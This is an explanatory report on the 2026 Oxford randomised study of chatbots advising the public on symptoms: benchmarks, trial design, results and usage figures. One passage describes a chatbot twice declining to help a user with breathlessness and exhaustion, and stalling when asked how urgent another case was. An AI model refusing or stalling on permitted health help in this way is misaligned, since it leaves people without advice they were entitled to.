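# How the 2026 Oxford study of chatbot medical advice was received

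## Asking chatbots about health, and how their advice is tested

On 9 February 2026 *Nature Medicine* published a randomised study, led from the University of Oxford, of whether chatbots help members of the public judge medical symptoms. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) reported that people who consulted a chatbot did no better than people who used the sources they would normally use at home. A month earlier, OpenAI had begun a limited release of ChatGPT Health, a section of its chatbot, ChatGPT, for health questions. OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week.

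A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. A chatbot is a product built on such a model. ChatGPT, for example, is a chatbot that has run on GPT-4o and other models. Researchers often query a model through the connection that programmers use, without the instructions and extra features that a company adds for the public, so testing GPT-4o this way is not quite the same as testing ChatGPT.

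Someone with a new symptom has to work out what it might be and where to seek care, if anywhere. The choice of what to do is called the disposition. In Britain the options, from least to most urgent, are self-care at home, a routine appointment with a general practitioner (GP), an urgent GP appointment, the accident and emergency department, and an ambulance. Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care and where they should get it. Advice is under-triage if it is less urgent than doctors judge right, and over-triage if it is more urgent. Telling someone with a blood clot in the lung to rest at home is under-triage, while sending someone with a cold to hospital is over-triage.

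A study of health advice needs to score the two answers separately, because a person can get one right and the other wrong. Someone who goes straight to hospital with a sudden terrible headache has made the most important choice correctly, even if they have never heard of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. A person might also correctly suspect pneumonia but stay in bed, which may be the wrong choice.

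### Licensing questions as evidence

For several years, the best-known evidence that an LLM could handle medical questions came from examinations for doctors. The usual benchmark, a fixed set of questions on which researchers score models, is MedQA. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) assembled it in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* from licensing examinations and mock tests in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. It has 12,723 questions in English.

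One of their sample questions concerns a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urinating for three days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend but had unprotected sex once on a recent trip. The question also includes his temperature, blood pressure and pulse, the findings of a physical examination, and the results of three urine tests. The test-taker must choose the most likely cause from four options: the organisms that cause chlamydia (the correct answer), tuberculosis and syphilis, and the disease lupus.

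Random guessing on four options yields about 25%, and in 2020 the best method that Jin and colleagues tried reached only 36.7% on the American questions. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports later scores of 60.2% for OpenAI's Codex in 2022, 86.1% for its GPT-4 in 2023 and 94.7% for the best model of 2026. Even Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, now scores higher than GPT-4 did in 2023. The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) has no single pass mark, but examinees typically need to answer about 60% of the multiple-choice items correctly to pass, a level that models reached in 2022.

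People understandably read these scores as a sign that chatbots could advise patients. Countries already use such exams to help decide who may practise medicine. Many of the questions describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or a next step, which resembles a doctor's work, and people can use the pass mark to compare chatbots with human doctors. Bean and colleagues observe that developers and researchers often rely on such benchmarks to check a system's safety and reliability before releasing it.

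A model that scores 60% on MedQA has not passed the USMLE. Jin and colleagues randomly deleted one wrong option from each American question, which makes guessing easier, and the last stage of the real examination also includes case simulations. The larger problem is that a model's score isn't backed by medical training. A newly licensed doctor has also spent years in supervised training, much of it questioning patients who ramble, forget and leave out embarrassing facts, so the examination can leave that skill largely untested.

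The sample question includes a urine culture and a list of four causes, but the man would have neither at home. He might type only that it hurts to urinate, and he might not mention the trip. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which builds a benchmark from real patients' questions, criticizes medical evaluations for often assuming complete and coherent input when patients give information in fragments and over several turns.

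The multiple-choice format also distorts scores. *ClinEdge* (2026) cites follow-up work finding that scores fall when researchers change or remove familiar answer options, so part of a high score reflects cues in the options. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) notes that models sometimes pick the right answer even when key parts of the question are missing. A model that scores 94.7% on MedQA still clearly has a lot of medical knowledge, but the benchmark can no longer separate good models from better ones, and it never measured whether a layperson could get that knowledge out of the model.

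Researchers can test a model in several ways that come closer to a consultation. They can give it a scenario, or vignette, which is a short written description of an invented patient's symptoms and history, with no answer options for the diagnosis. The model still receives all the facts at once, in clear prose. To make the facts emerge in conversation, researchers can instruct a second LLM to play the patient. This simulated patient is cheap and can repeat the exercise hundreds of times, but it may not leave out the details a worried person would. Researchers can also recruit people, give them a scenario and a chatbot, and score what they decide. This is slow and expensive, but it is the only one of these methods that measures whether people use the advice.

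### The "front door"

Bean and colleagues write that people have suggested chatbots as a "new front door" to healthcare, a first point of contact that would widen access to medical expertise and relieve overburdened services. The German news site heise online, in *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, attributed the idea to a strategy paper by Britain's National Health Service (NHS).

"Front door" has more than one meaning. On NHS England's *Digital Access* page, which the Oxford paper cites for the phrase, it means the channels through which patients reach a GP practice: telephone, website, online consultation forms, video appointments, text messages and the NHS App. The list does not include chatbots that judge symptoms. Staff at the practice still decide what the patient needs.

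The UK government's *Fit for the future* (2025), its ten-year plan for the NHS in England, comes much closer to proposing a chatbot that gives advice. The plan would make the NHS App "a full front door to the entire NHS" by 2028. A tool within the app, My NHS GP, would take a patient's description of symptoms, ask follow-up questions and give personalised guidance at any hour. It could triage patients by recommending self-care or directing them to a pharmacy, a GP or emergency care. The government describes the tool as a source of advice for non-urgent care and promises to design it with clinicians, but it specifies only "AI-algorithms", which need not mean an LLM.

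The government wants the app to offer advice because patients struggle to get GP appointments and to work out which service is right for them. If more people take advice from the app, the government also expects to spend less on 111, the NHS telephone line for medical help, and to free up face-to-face care for patients with complex needs. According to Full Fact's *Is the government on track to make the NHS App*, the app's roadmap doesn't mention My Choices or My Specialist, two other tools in the plan, although NHS England says the roadmap will evolve to match the plan.

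The case for using a chatbot for triage depends on how often it over-triages, which fills the clinics it was supposed to relieve, and how often it under-triages, which leaves ill people at home. A score on medical licensing questions doesn't directly measure either.

### Doctors with AI help

When the Oxford group began its work, there was already some evidence from doctors that a capable system does not automatically make its user more capable.

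The first study tested an image classifier, whereas the later ones tested an LLM. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first circulated in 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without the classifier's predictions. The predictions were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against the combined judgement of five experienced specialists. Yet seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average. Their diagnoses improved when the classifier was highly confident and got worse when it was uncertain.

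The radiologists moved their estimates towards the predictions, but Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes in how they did so. They gave the predictions too little weight, which on its own would only have lost some of the benefit. They also treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image, so they partly counted the same evidence twice. In the researchers' model, the second mistake is the one that can make a radiologist do worse with the prediction than without it.

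The main early test of LLMs was a trial with 50 American doctors, which Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran at the end of 2023 and reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). The doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. For each case, they named possible diagnoses, gave the findings for and against them, and proposed next steps. Graders who did not know which doctors had used the model scored the answers. The trial also illustrates four terms that recur in the argument over the Oxford study.

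*Random assignment* means choosing by chance who gets the tool. Here, 25 doctors got GPT-4 and 25 did not. Random assignment tends to spread skill, experience and liking for computers evenly between the groups, so a clear difference in their scores suggests that the tool caused it.

A *control group* does the same task without the tool, providing a baseline for judging the results of those who use it. The 25 doctors in this control group used their ordinary resources, such as Google and medical reference works, and had a median score of 74%. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%.

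A *95% confidence interval* is a range around an estimate that shows how precise the estimate is. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true difference. Goh and colleagues estimated the benefit of GPT-4 at 2 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to 8, so their data fit anything from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain. When an interval includes zero, the trial has neither shown a difference nor ruled one out. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* correctly interprets this interval as excluding a large benefit but not a modest one.

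An *odds ratio* is one group's odds of success divided by another's, where the odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. If 60 of 100 people with a tool answer correctly, their odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5; if 50 of 100 do so without it, their odds are 1, and the odds ratio is 1.5. People with the tool are then 1.2 times as likely to answer correctly (60% against 50%), though readers often take an odds ratio of 1.5 to mean "one and a half times as likely". For reaching an at least partly correct final diagnosis, Goh and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.9 in favour of the doctors with GPT-4, but the confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 4.0, which includes 1, the value for no difference.

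A secondary result drew attention. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases, and the researchers estimated that it scored 16 points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 2 to 30). That figure comes from three runs of the model with a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand, while the doctors had to write their own. Better prompting might therefore close part of the gap, as Goh and colleagues suggest, but the trial did not test why the doctors failed to benefit.

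The Oxford paper cites this finding through *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), which reused the figures as a comparison for a newer model, OpenAI's o1-preview. That model scored 97% on the same six cases. Bean and colleagues write that doctors with an LLM "only marginally outperformed" doctors without one, but the trial's interval spans zero, so it does not establish that they did better.

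Besides using vignettes, Brodeur and colleagues compared the o1 model with two senior doctors on the records of 79 real emergency patients in Boston. At the first stage, when a patient has just arrived and little is known, the model named the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 65.8% of cases, against 54.4% and 48.1% for the doctors. *Science* published the work in April 2026, as Smithsonian Magazine reported. The comparison is stronger evidence of ability than an examination score, but trained hospital staff had written the records and so had already chosen what to include.

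Doctors do sometimes benefit from a chatbot's help. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial with 92 physicians in which GPT-4 raised scores on five cases about managing a patient's care by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) but added about two minutes per case. Doctors using the model can also score about as well as the model alone. Brodeur and colleagues give median scores on five management cases of 42% for GPT-4 alone, 41% for doctors who used it and 34% for doctors without it.

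It was hard to predict from any of this how the general public would fare. Unlike doctors, laypeople may not know which symptoms are worth reporting or be able to recognise a poor suggestion. But they also start with less medical knowledge, so they have more to gain from a model that has a lot of it.

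## The Oxford experiment: what was done and what was found

Bean and colleagues tested chatbots with human participants to find out whether a model's medical knowledge reaches laypeople. They also gave the participants' scenarios directly to the models, so they could measure how much performance dropped when a person worked through the scenario with the model.

### Scenarios and correct answers

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, starting from summaries by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues clinical guidelines for the NHS. They picked illnesses whose symptoms a patient could describe without medical vocabulary. Some were dangerous, such as subarachnoid haemorrhage, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and pneumonia. Others were painful or lasting: gallstones, renal colic (usually the pain of a kidney stone), ulcerative colitis, anaemia and tinnitus.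 The mildest were allergic rhinitis (which includes hay fever) and the common cold. The doctors revised each scenario until all three agreed on the best of the five British dispositions, from self-care to an ambulance.

Four other doctors then read the scenarios without knowing the intended answers. They listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, along with the more serious "red flag" conditions. The researchers merged the four lists, so each scenario had several relevant conditions. For the haemorrhage scenario these included meningitis and cluster headache, and a participant who named either was marked correct. For every scenario, the doctors' lists included the illness that the first three doctors had based it on.

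The haemorrhage scenario describes a 20-year-old engineering student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. VentureBeat's *Just add humans* reports that the scenario includes an important symptom, pain when looking down, but also mentions that the student drinks regularly and has just finished some stressful exams. The researchers added surplus details to every scenario so that participants, like patients, would have to work out what was relevant.

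### Participants and scoring

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between 21 August and 14 October 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant received £2.25. The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups, balancing each to resemble the UK's adult population. Three groups used a chatbot, and the fourth was the control group.

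The 340 people in the first arm used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers chose because the public was most likely to use it. Another 343 used Meta's Llama 3, an open-weight model that other developers can build into medical products, and 314 used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. Participants in all three arms saw the same chat window and did not know which model they were using. The researchers reached the models through an API, the interface programmers use, so the people with GPT-4o were not using ChatGPT itself.

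The 301 people in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, most often the NHS's, so the study was partly comparing chatbots with a free website written for patients. Some people did not follow their instructions, but Bean and colleagues analysed everyone in the group they had been assigned to, so the results measure the effect of telling people to use a chatbot.

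Each participant worked through up to two randomly drawn scenarios, and people in the chatbot arms had to send at least one message about each. The researchers then asked participants which healthcare service they needed, with the five dispositions as options, and why. They asked them to name all the specific medical conditions they considered relevant. The researchers stopped when each arm had produced 600 responses, 2,400 in all.

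A disposition counted as correct only if it matched the doctors' choice exactly. If the doctors had chosen an ambulance, someone who chose the emergency department was marked wrong, as was someone who chose to stay at home. The second question was easier to get right, because participants needed to name only one relevant condition and lost no marks for wrong ones. A program compared the answers with the doctors' lists, allowing for misspellings. On 200 answers the researchers had scored by hand, it wrongly accepted two and wrongly rejected two.

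### Results

When the models received the full text of a scenario and the same questions, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. These averages come from 60 attempts by each model at each scenario. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right disposition in less than 44.2%.

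The table gives the figures Bean and colleagues report for each arm. Its third row shows the 95% confidence interval for the average number of relevant conditions in a participant's final answer.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
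| Relevant conditions per participant's answer | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Model alone chose the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |

The control group was significantly better at naming relevant conditions than each of the chatbot groups. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of all chatbot users combined (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), and its odds of naming a red-flag condition were 1.57 times theirs (1.28 to 1.92). The paper's abstract states only that chatbot users were "no better than the control group" on either question, which is true but omits that they were worse at naming conditions.

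The journal article plots the control group's score without printing the number, which an earlier version gave as 47.0%. VentureBeat quoted that figure but also wrote that the control group was "76% more likely" to identify the right conditions, a common misreading of an odds ratio. The best chatbot arm scored 34.5%, so people in the control group were about 1.4 times as likely to name a relevant condition. The gap of at least 12 percentage points is still large.

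No chatbot arm differed significantly from the control group on dispositions. Participants overall chose correctly 43.0% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing at random among five options. The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm from chatbots to people's decisions about where to seek care, because with 600 responses in each arm, the margin of error on a difference between two arms is roughly 5 or 6 percentage points in either direction.

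The models alone were also much weaker at choosing dispositions than at naming conditions. A participant who followed Llama 3's own answer exactly would still have gone to the wrong place about half the time, and the difference between Llama 3 alone and the people who used it was not statistically significant. In naming conditions, accuracy fell from 94.9% for the models alone to about a third for the people using them. The fall was smaller for dispositions, which decide whether an ill person gets care, from 56.3% to somewhere in the low forties.

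In all four arms, including the control group, participants who chose wrongly tended to choose something less urgent than the doctors had. GPT-4o may have made people slightly more cautious. A randomly chosen response from its users would be more urgent than one from the control group about 54% of the time, counting ties as half, but the researchers did not regard this as significant. They had looked for such a shift because a company might prefer its chatbot to send too many people to a doctor, which could overwhelm health services.

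In a final survey, participants said whether they would recommend LLMs to friends or family for medical purposes. People who had used GPT-4o were more willing to do so than the control group, although they had named fewer relevant conditions, so a user's satisfaction is evidently a poor guide to whether a chatbot has helped.

### The preprint

The group had released these results in spring 2025 as a preprint, a version made public before a journal publishes it. The preprint was titled *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. *Nature Medicine* received the manuscript on 4 May 2025 and accepted it on 22 October.

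The preprint drew attention mostly from the technology press and doctors. VentureBeat, which writes for businesses, took it as a warning to companies about to release customer-service chatbots they had tested only on prepared questions. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* reported the control group's 47% correctly and pointed out that the researchers had not tested ChatGPT as the public uses it, an objection raised again in 2026.

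*The Doctor*, the British Medical Association's magazine, covered the work on 10 July 2025. *Bot-ched advice* (Blackburn, 2025) quoted Rebecca Payne, the GP who was the study's clinical lead, as surprised by how badly the chatbots did with patients. Payne compared a model that passes medical exams to a learner driver who has passed only the theory test. Doctors and developers could therefore have known the main findings more than half a year before they made headlines.

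### From the scenario to the answer

GPT-4o named a relevant condition in about 95 of 100 cases when given the full scenario, and in about 66 of 100 when talking with a participant. Participants' final answers included one in about 34 of 100. The rate fell by about 30 points between the full-scenario test and the conversations, and by about 30 more between the conversations and the final answers.

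Bean and colleagues think the first loss suggests that participants did not give the model the necessary information. That is probably the main cause, but the model's task also differed between the two situations. The researchers asked it directly to name the relevant conditions, whereas a participant might ask only whether to see a doctor, which the model could answer sensibly without giving a diagnosis.

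The second loss is harder to explain, because the chatbot had already suggested a relevant condition to these participants. Even if every correct answer came from the chatbot, nearly half of the GPT-4o users who saw a relevant suggestion left it out of their final answer.

One reason is that the models mixed good suggestions with worse ones. They mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. Participants could hardly tell which suggestions were better. They then listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were on the doctors' lists, only slightly more than the roughly 34% expected if they had picked blindly from the chatbot's suggestions.

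The scoring made this loss look somewhat worse than it would be in practice. Wrong conditions didn't lower the score, so a GPT-4o user who copied down every condition the model mentioned would have been right about 66% of the time. This rule penalised participants for trying to narrow the list, which is reasonable when someone is worried and wants to know what is wrong. But the control group answered under the same rule and still did better, so the rule can't account for the difference between the groups.

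Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in 73.2% of conversations, more often than the other two models did, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions in the end.

### What people typed

To see how the conversations went wrong, the researchers read 30 of the 1,800, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of those 16 participants added symptoms later, either unprompted or in response to the model's questions, and the other nine never supplied the rest.

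With only thirty conversations, the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about a third to about 70%, if they were a random sample of all the conversations. The count also covers only missing information, not who was to blame for the result. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, went further than the researchers had when it attributed about half of the mistakes to "user error".

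One participant with the gallstones scenario sent Command R+ an incomplete message, describing severe stomach pains that lasted up to an hour, could cause vomiting and seemed to follow a takeaway meal. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer. According to Bean and colleagues, the participant had left out the location, severity and frequency of the pain. But the participant did write "severe", so the model had slightly more information than this account implies. It could also have asked where the pain was.

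The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the user gave more detail. In two others, it focused almost entirely on a single irrelevant term, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In another, it gave a British participant part of an American phone number and also recommended calling Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number.

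Participants also used the chatbots in different ways. Several asked mostly closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to raise anything else. Two explained their choice in words that would suit a human adviser, and one of them wrote that the AI had "seemed pretty confident". Another participant held back some symptoms and later used them to check the model's suggestions. One user with the renal colic scenario noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms, corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

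*How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, looks more closely at the models' side of the conversation. Two experts rated 12 of the conversations with an instrument designed for selecting medical students, without knowing which model had written the replies or whether the participant had chosen correctly. They found the models polite but poor at structuring a conversation, which includes asking targeted questions at the right time. The models rarely asked such questions.

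In one of these conversations, the chatbot told a user with months of abdominal pain that vomiting twice a week was a cause for concern. When the user asked how urgent it was and whether to be seen that day, the chatbot replied that it had found no relevant information. The user repeated the question and again got no answer, although participants had to judge urgency as part of the experiment.

In another conversation, the chatbot twice declined to help a user playing an exhausted and breathless 26-year-old new mother, and recommended a professional each time. It then suggested angina and heart attack. It mentioned anaemia only after the user had described nearly fainting and looking pale, and had asked for all the possible causes.

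Amelung and colleagues chose the longest conversations from only two scenarios, so these cases probably have more problems than most. They still make it hard to blame the first loss on careless users alone. Andrew Bean, the Oxford study's lead author, told The Star that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do, and that users should not have to write the perfect message.

### The two headaches

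In the study's best-known example, two participants both used GPT-4o for the same scenario, the student with the brain haemorrhage.

The first described "a terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down, and light that hurt the eyes. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache. It recommended resting in a dark, quiet room, drinking fluids, taking an over-the-counter painkiller, and seeing a healthcare professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse.

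The second user wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and repeated that it had come on suddenly. This user also reported having a stiff neck, being unable to stand light and finding it hard to concentrate, and asked what to do. GPT-4o replied that this could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage and that the user should go to the emergency room or call the emergency services.

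Bean and colleagues call the two messages very similar. They share three symptoms, but only the second says that the headache started suddenly. A sudden, severe headache is the classic sign of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, so a doctor would also be more alarmed by the second message. The scenario mentions the sudden onset, so the first participant had this fact and left it out.

GPT-4o's first reply was still dangerous. A terrible headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis, whether it starts suddenly or gradually, but the reply included no warning of this and no question about how the headache began. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* says the advice to rest in a dark room might be fatal for a patient with a haemorrhage.

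Bean told The Star that "very, very small words make very big differences". The two messages fit that description, but they are not enough to establish which words mattered, because they differed in several ways and a model can give different replies even to an identical message. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that nobody knows why the advice changed so much.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

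The researchers also asked whether cheaper tests would have revealed the problem in advance. They began with MedQA, the collection of licensing questions, and picked 236 that mentioned conditions relevant to their ten scenarios. For each scenario, they compared each model's score on the related questions with the score of the people who had used that model. This gave 30 comparisons for naming conditions and 30 for dispositions.

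The model's exam score was higher than its users' score in all 30 comparisons for conditions and in 26 of the 30 for dispositions. In several cases a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

Models unsurprisingly score higher on multiple-choice questions than people do on a different and harder task. The more useful finding is that the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated, so the scenarios where a model did best on the exam questions were not the ones where it helped people most. However, some of the exam scores rest on very few questions, with only six for tinnitus and ten for subarachnoid haemorrhage, and such noisy scores would hide a weak relationship. A comparison across ten scenarios also can't show whether people do better with a model that has a higher overall exam score, which would take many more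 than three models to test.

In the second test, the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients. They instructed GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge, consult one of the three models by describing the symptoms in short, plain messages, and then answer the same two questions. They ran each scenario ten times with each model, for a total of 300 conversations.

The simulated patients chose the right disposition in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, doing much better than the human participants on both measures. People given the same scenario and model disagreed with one another, but in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right disposition or none did.

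The simulation might still have been useful if it had predicted which scenarios people would find hard. To test this, the researchers fitted a straight line relating people's scores on each scenario to those of the simulated patients. A slope of 1 would have meant that where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, people also tended to score 10 points higher. For dispositions the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+, and only the first was clearly above zero. For conditions they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, which amounts to no relationship.

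Simulated patients reproduced part of the problem. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the whole scenario, but simulated patients who consulted them did so in only 60.7%. More than half of the total drop between the models alone and real users therefore occurred without any human in the conversation. Having to draw the facts out of a patient, message by message, seems to make the task harder for a model whoever is typing. A developer who relied on this simulation would have noticed that difficulty but badly underestimated how much worse real people did.

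### Changes of plan and stated limits

The researchers preregistered the human experiment by publishing its design and planned analysis before they collected the data. This makes it harder to search the data for a striking result afterwards. They report two departures from the plan.

Technical problems led to the first change. The researchers replaced 98 participants in the GPT-4o and Llama 3 arms because the models sometimes failed to reply in time. They replaced another 13 who had appeared in more than one arm because of a software error at Prolific. They had planned on 300 people per arm with two responses each, but changed this to 600 responses per arm with at most two from any one person, so the number of participants differs between arms. The change looks harmless, since the number of responses stayed the same.

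Another 493 people started the study but did not finish it. Of these, 392 left during the opening survey, before they had seen a chatbot or a scenario. The other 101 were spread fairly evenly, with 20 from the control group and between 25 and 30 from each of the other groups. If many more people had dropped out of the chatbot groups than the control group, the groups might no longer have been comparable.

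The second departure matters more for how to read the paper. After preregistration, the researchers added all the model-only experiments to help explain what they had found with people. These include the one that produced the 94.9% figure, the MedQA comparison and the simulated patients. The comparison between chatbot users and the control group was part of the original plan, so of the two main results it is better protected from choices made after seeing the results. Most accounts of the study put the contrast between 94.9% and 34.5% first. Chance is very unlikely to have produced such a large gap, but the researchers chose to make this comparison when they already knew how the participants had done.

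Bean and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were not ill, read about symptoms someone else had written down, and felt none of the urgency or stress of deciding about their own pain. The researchers used invented cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and recommend more realistic tests once models succeed on these. Stress could make real patients worse at describing their symptoms, but real patients also know where it hurts and can answer questions that a scenario does not cover, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

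The authors say the ten conditions are common, with symptoms people may already recognise, and accept that results might differ for rare or unusual illnesses. Familiar illnesses probably favoured the control group, since someone who already suspects hay fever needs only a quick search to confirm it. A chatbot might be more useful to someone who doesn't know what to search for.

They also called their results a lower bound on performance, because newer or specialised models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks. They left open whether people would do better with such models or whether the gap between model and user would widen. The data were 16 months old by the time the paper appeared. The authors nevertheless concluded that none of the three models was ready to advise patients directly, and recommended that developers and regulators test such systems with real users before releasing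 them.

On 17 April 2026, the journal corrected a misprint on the axes of two charts, where the label 40 had appeared as 80 (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026, *Publisher Correction*). The correction did not change any of the study's results.

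## January 2026: ChatGPT Health and the number of people asking

On 7 January 2026, while the Oxford paper was awaiting publication, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records, Apple Health and apps such as MyFitnessPal, which tracks diet. The chatbot can then use this data, for example to describe how a person's cholesterol has changed. OpenAI suggested using it to understand test results, prepare for appointments, plan diet and exercise, and compare insurance options.

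OpenAI stores Health conversations, files and "memories" (facts that ChatGPT keeps about a user) separately from other chats. ChatGPT may use information from an ordinary chat, such as a recent house move, in a Health conversation, but it does not use information from Health in other chats. OpenAI also says that it does not train its foundation models on Health conversations.

Over two years, more than 260 physicians had together given OpenAI feedback on its models' answers more than 600,000 times. The company used their input to create HealthBench, a benchmark that scores answers to health questions against doctors' criteria. According to OpenAI, the physicians' work also influenced how urgently the model encourages people to see a clinician.

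OpenAI nevertheless described the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and said it would support doctors' care, not replace it. That description does not clearly cover triage, since advice on whether to see a doctor tonight or wait a week is neither a diagnosis nor a treatment. OpenAI had worked on that kind of advice, but its HealthBench benchmark measures the quality of the model's answer, while the Oxford study measured what people decided after reading one.

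At first, only a small group from a waiting list could use ChatGPT Health. People with Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts could apply, unless they were in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. OpenAI's announcement did not explain the exclusion, but Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* attributed it to local regulations that require additional compliance measures. The links to medical records worked only in the United States. OpenAI planned to open ChatGPT Health to all users within weeks, but did not release it to US adults generally until July.

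People in Britain, where the Oxford group had recruited its participants, could still ask ordinary ChatGPT health questions, as could everyone else. OpenAI's usage figures from January cover this ordinary use, not ChatGPT Health.

### How many people ask

Axios published the first numbers two days before the launch, in *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). It first reported that the 40 million were Americans, then corrected the headline and the story because the figure is global. The figure came from OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), which contains three of the four figures below. The fourth is from the launch announcement.

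| Figure | What OpenAI counted | Subject, in OpenAI's words |
|---|---|---|
| Over 5% | Share of all ChatGPT messages worldwide | Healthcare |
| One in four of more than 800 million | Weekly users who sent at least one prompt | Healthcare |
| Over 40 million | People per day | Healthcare |
| Over 230 million | People per week | Health and wellness |

Within a few days, OpenAI had published two weekly totals, about 200 million (a quarter of 800 million) and over 230 million. Both could be correct. "Health and wellness" sounds broader than "healthcare" and could include questions about exercise or sleep. ChatGPT may also have had more users when OpenAI made the second count. The company did not explain the difference.

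The daily figure is consistent with either total. If 40 million people ask on any given day, the daily counts add up to 280 million over a week, an average of 1.4 days for each of the 200 million people who asked that week. Each of them asked on at least one day, so on these rounded numbers at least 60% asked on only one day that week.

OpenAI's figures for health messages, over 5% of the total and "billions" a week, are harder to reconcile. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by OpenAI staff and outside economists of messages sent up to July 2025, allows a rough check. Co-author David Deming wrote on the blog forklightning that people were sending more than 260 million messages a day about learning, and that tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of all messages. These figures imply about 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 18 billion a week,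 and 5% of that is about 0.9 billion. For "billions" to be right, either traffic had more than doubled by the end of 2025 or the health share was well above 5%.

### What counts as a health question

OpenAI's January report did not define a healthcare message and described its source only as anonymized message data. More is known about the 2025 study's method: GPT-5 sorted individual messages into 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages for context, and the researchers checked its labels against human judgements. One topic combined health, fitness, beauty and self-care. If OpenAI used a similar category in January, the 40 million would include people asking about skincare routines.

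The count of healthcare messages also includes insurance. OpenAI reported 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week about bills, claims, coverage and comparing plans, a number that many news stories repeated. These messages barely affect the overall count, since they make up about 0.2% of even the lower total of 0.9 billion.

OpenAI also reported that seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside clinic hours, which it defined as 8am to 5pm. If people asked evenly around the clock, about 63% of conversations would fall outside those nine hours. Because people sleep for part of the remaining time, the reported figure still suggests some preference for evenings, but a weaker one than "seven in ten" implies.

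Microsoft has published a fuller breakdown for its chatbot, Copilot. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026. The largest group, about 40%, were requests for general information, such as how a medication works. EMARKETER's *Microsoft launches AI-powered Copilot Health for patient data and insights* reports that 11% were about symptoms, 9% about fitness and 8% about existing conditions and their care. The rest included conversations about finding a doctor, filling in forms, studying for exams and setting up fitness apps.

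The symptom group also includes reading laboratory results and checking side effects. About a third of the group, or just under 4% of all the health conversations, concerned new or unexpected symptoms, the situation closest to the Oxford scenarios. Costa-Gomes and colleagues regard their figures for personal questions as a lower bound, because the classifier treated ambiguous questions as general ones. For example, someone who asks about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, may well be taking it. If people ask ChatGPT about the same things they ask Copilot about, 4% of 40 million would still be more than a million people a day.

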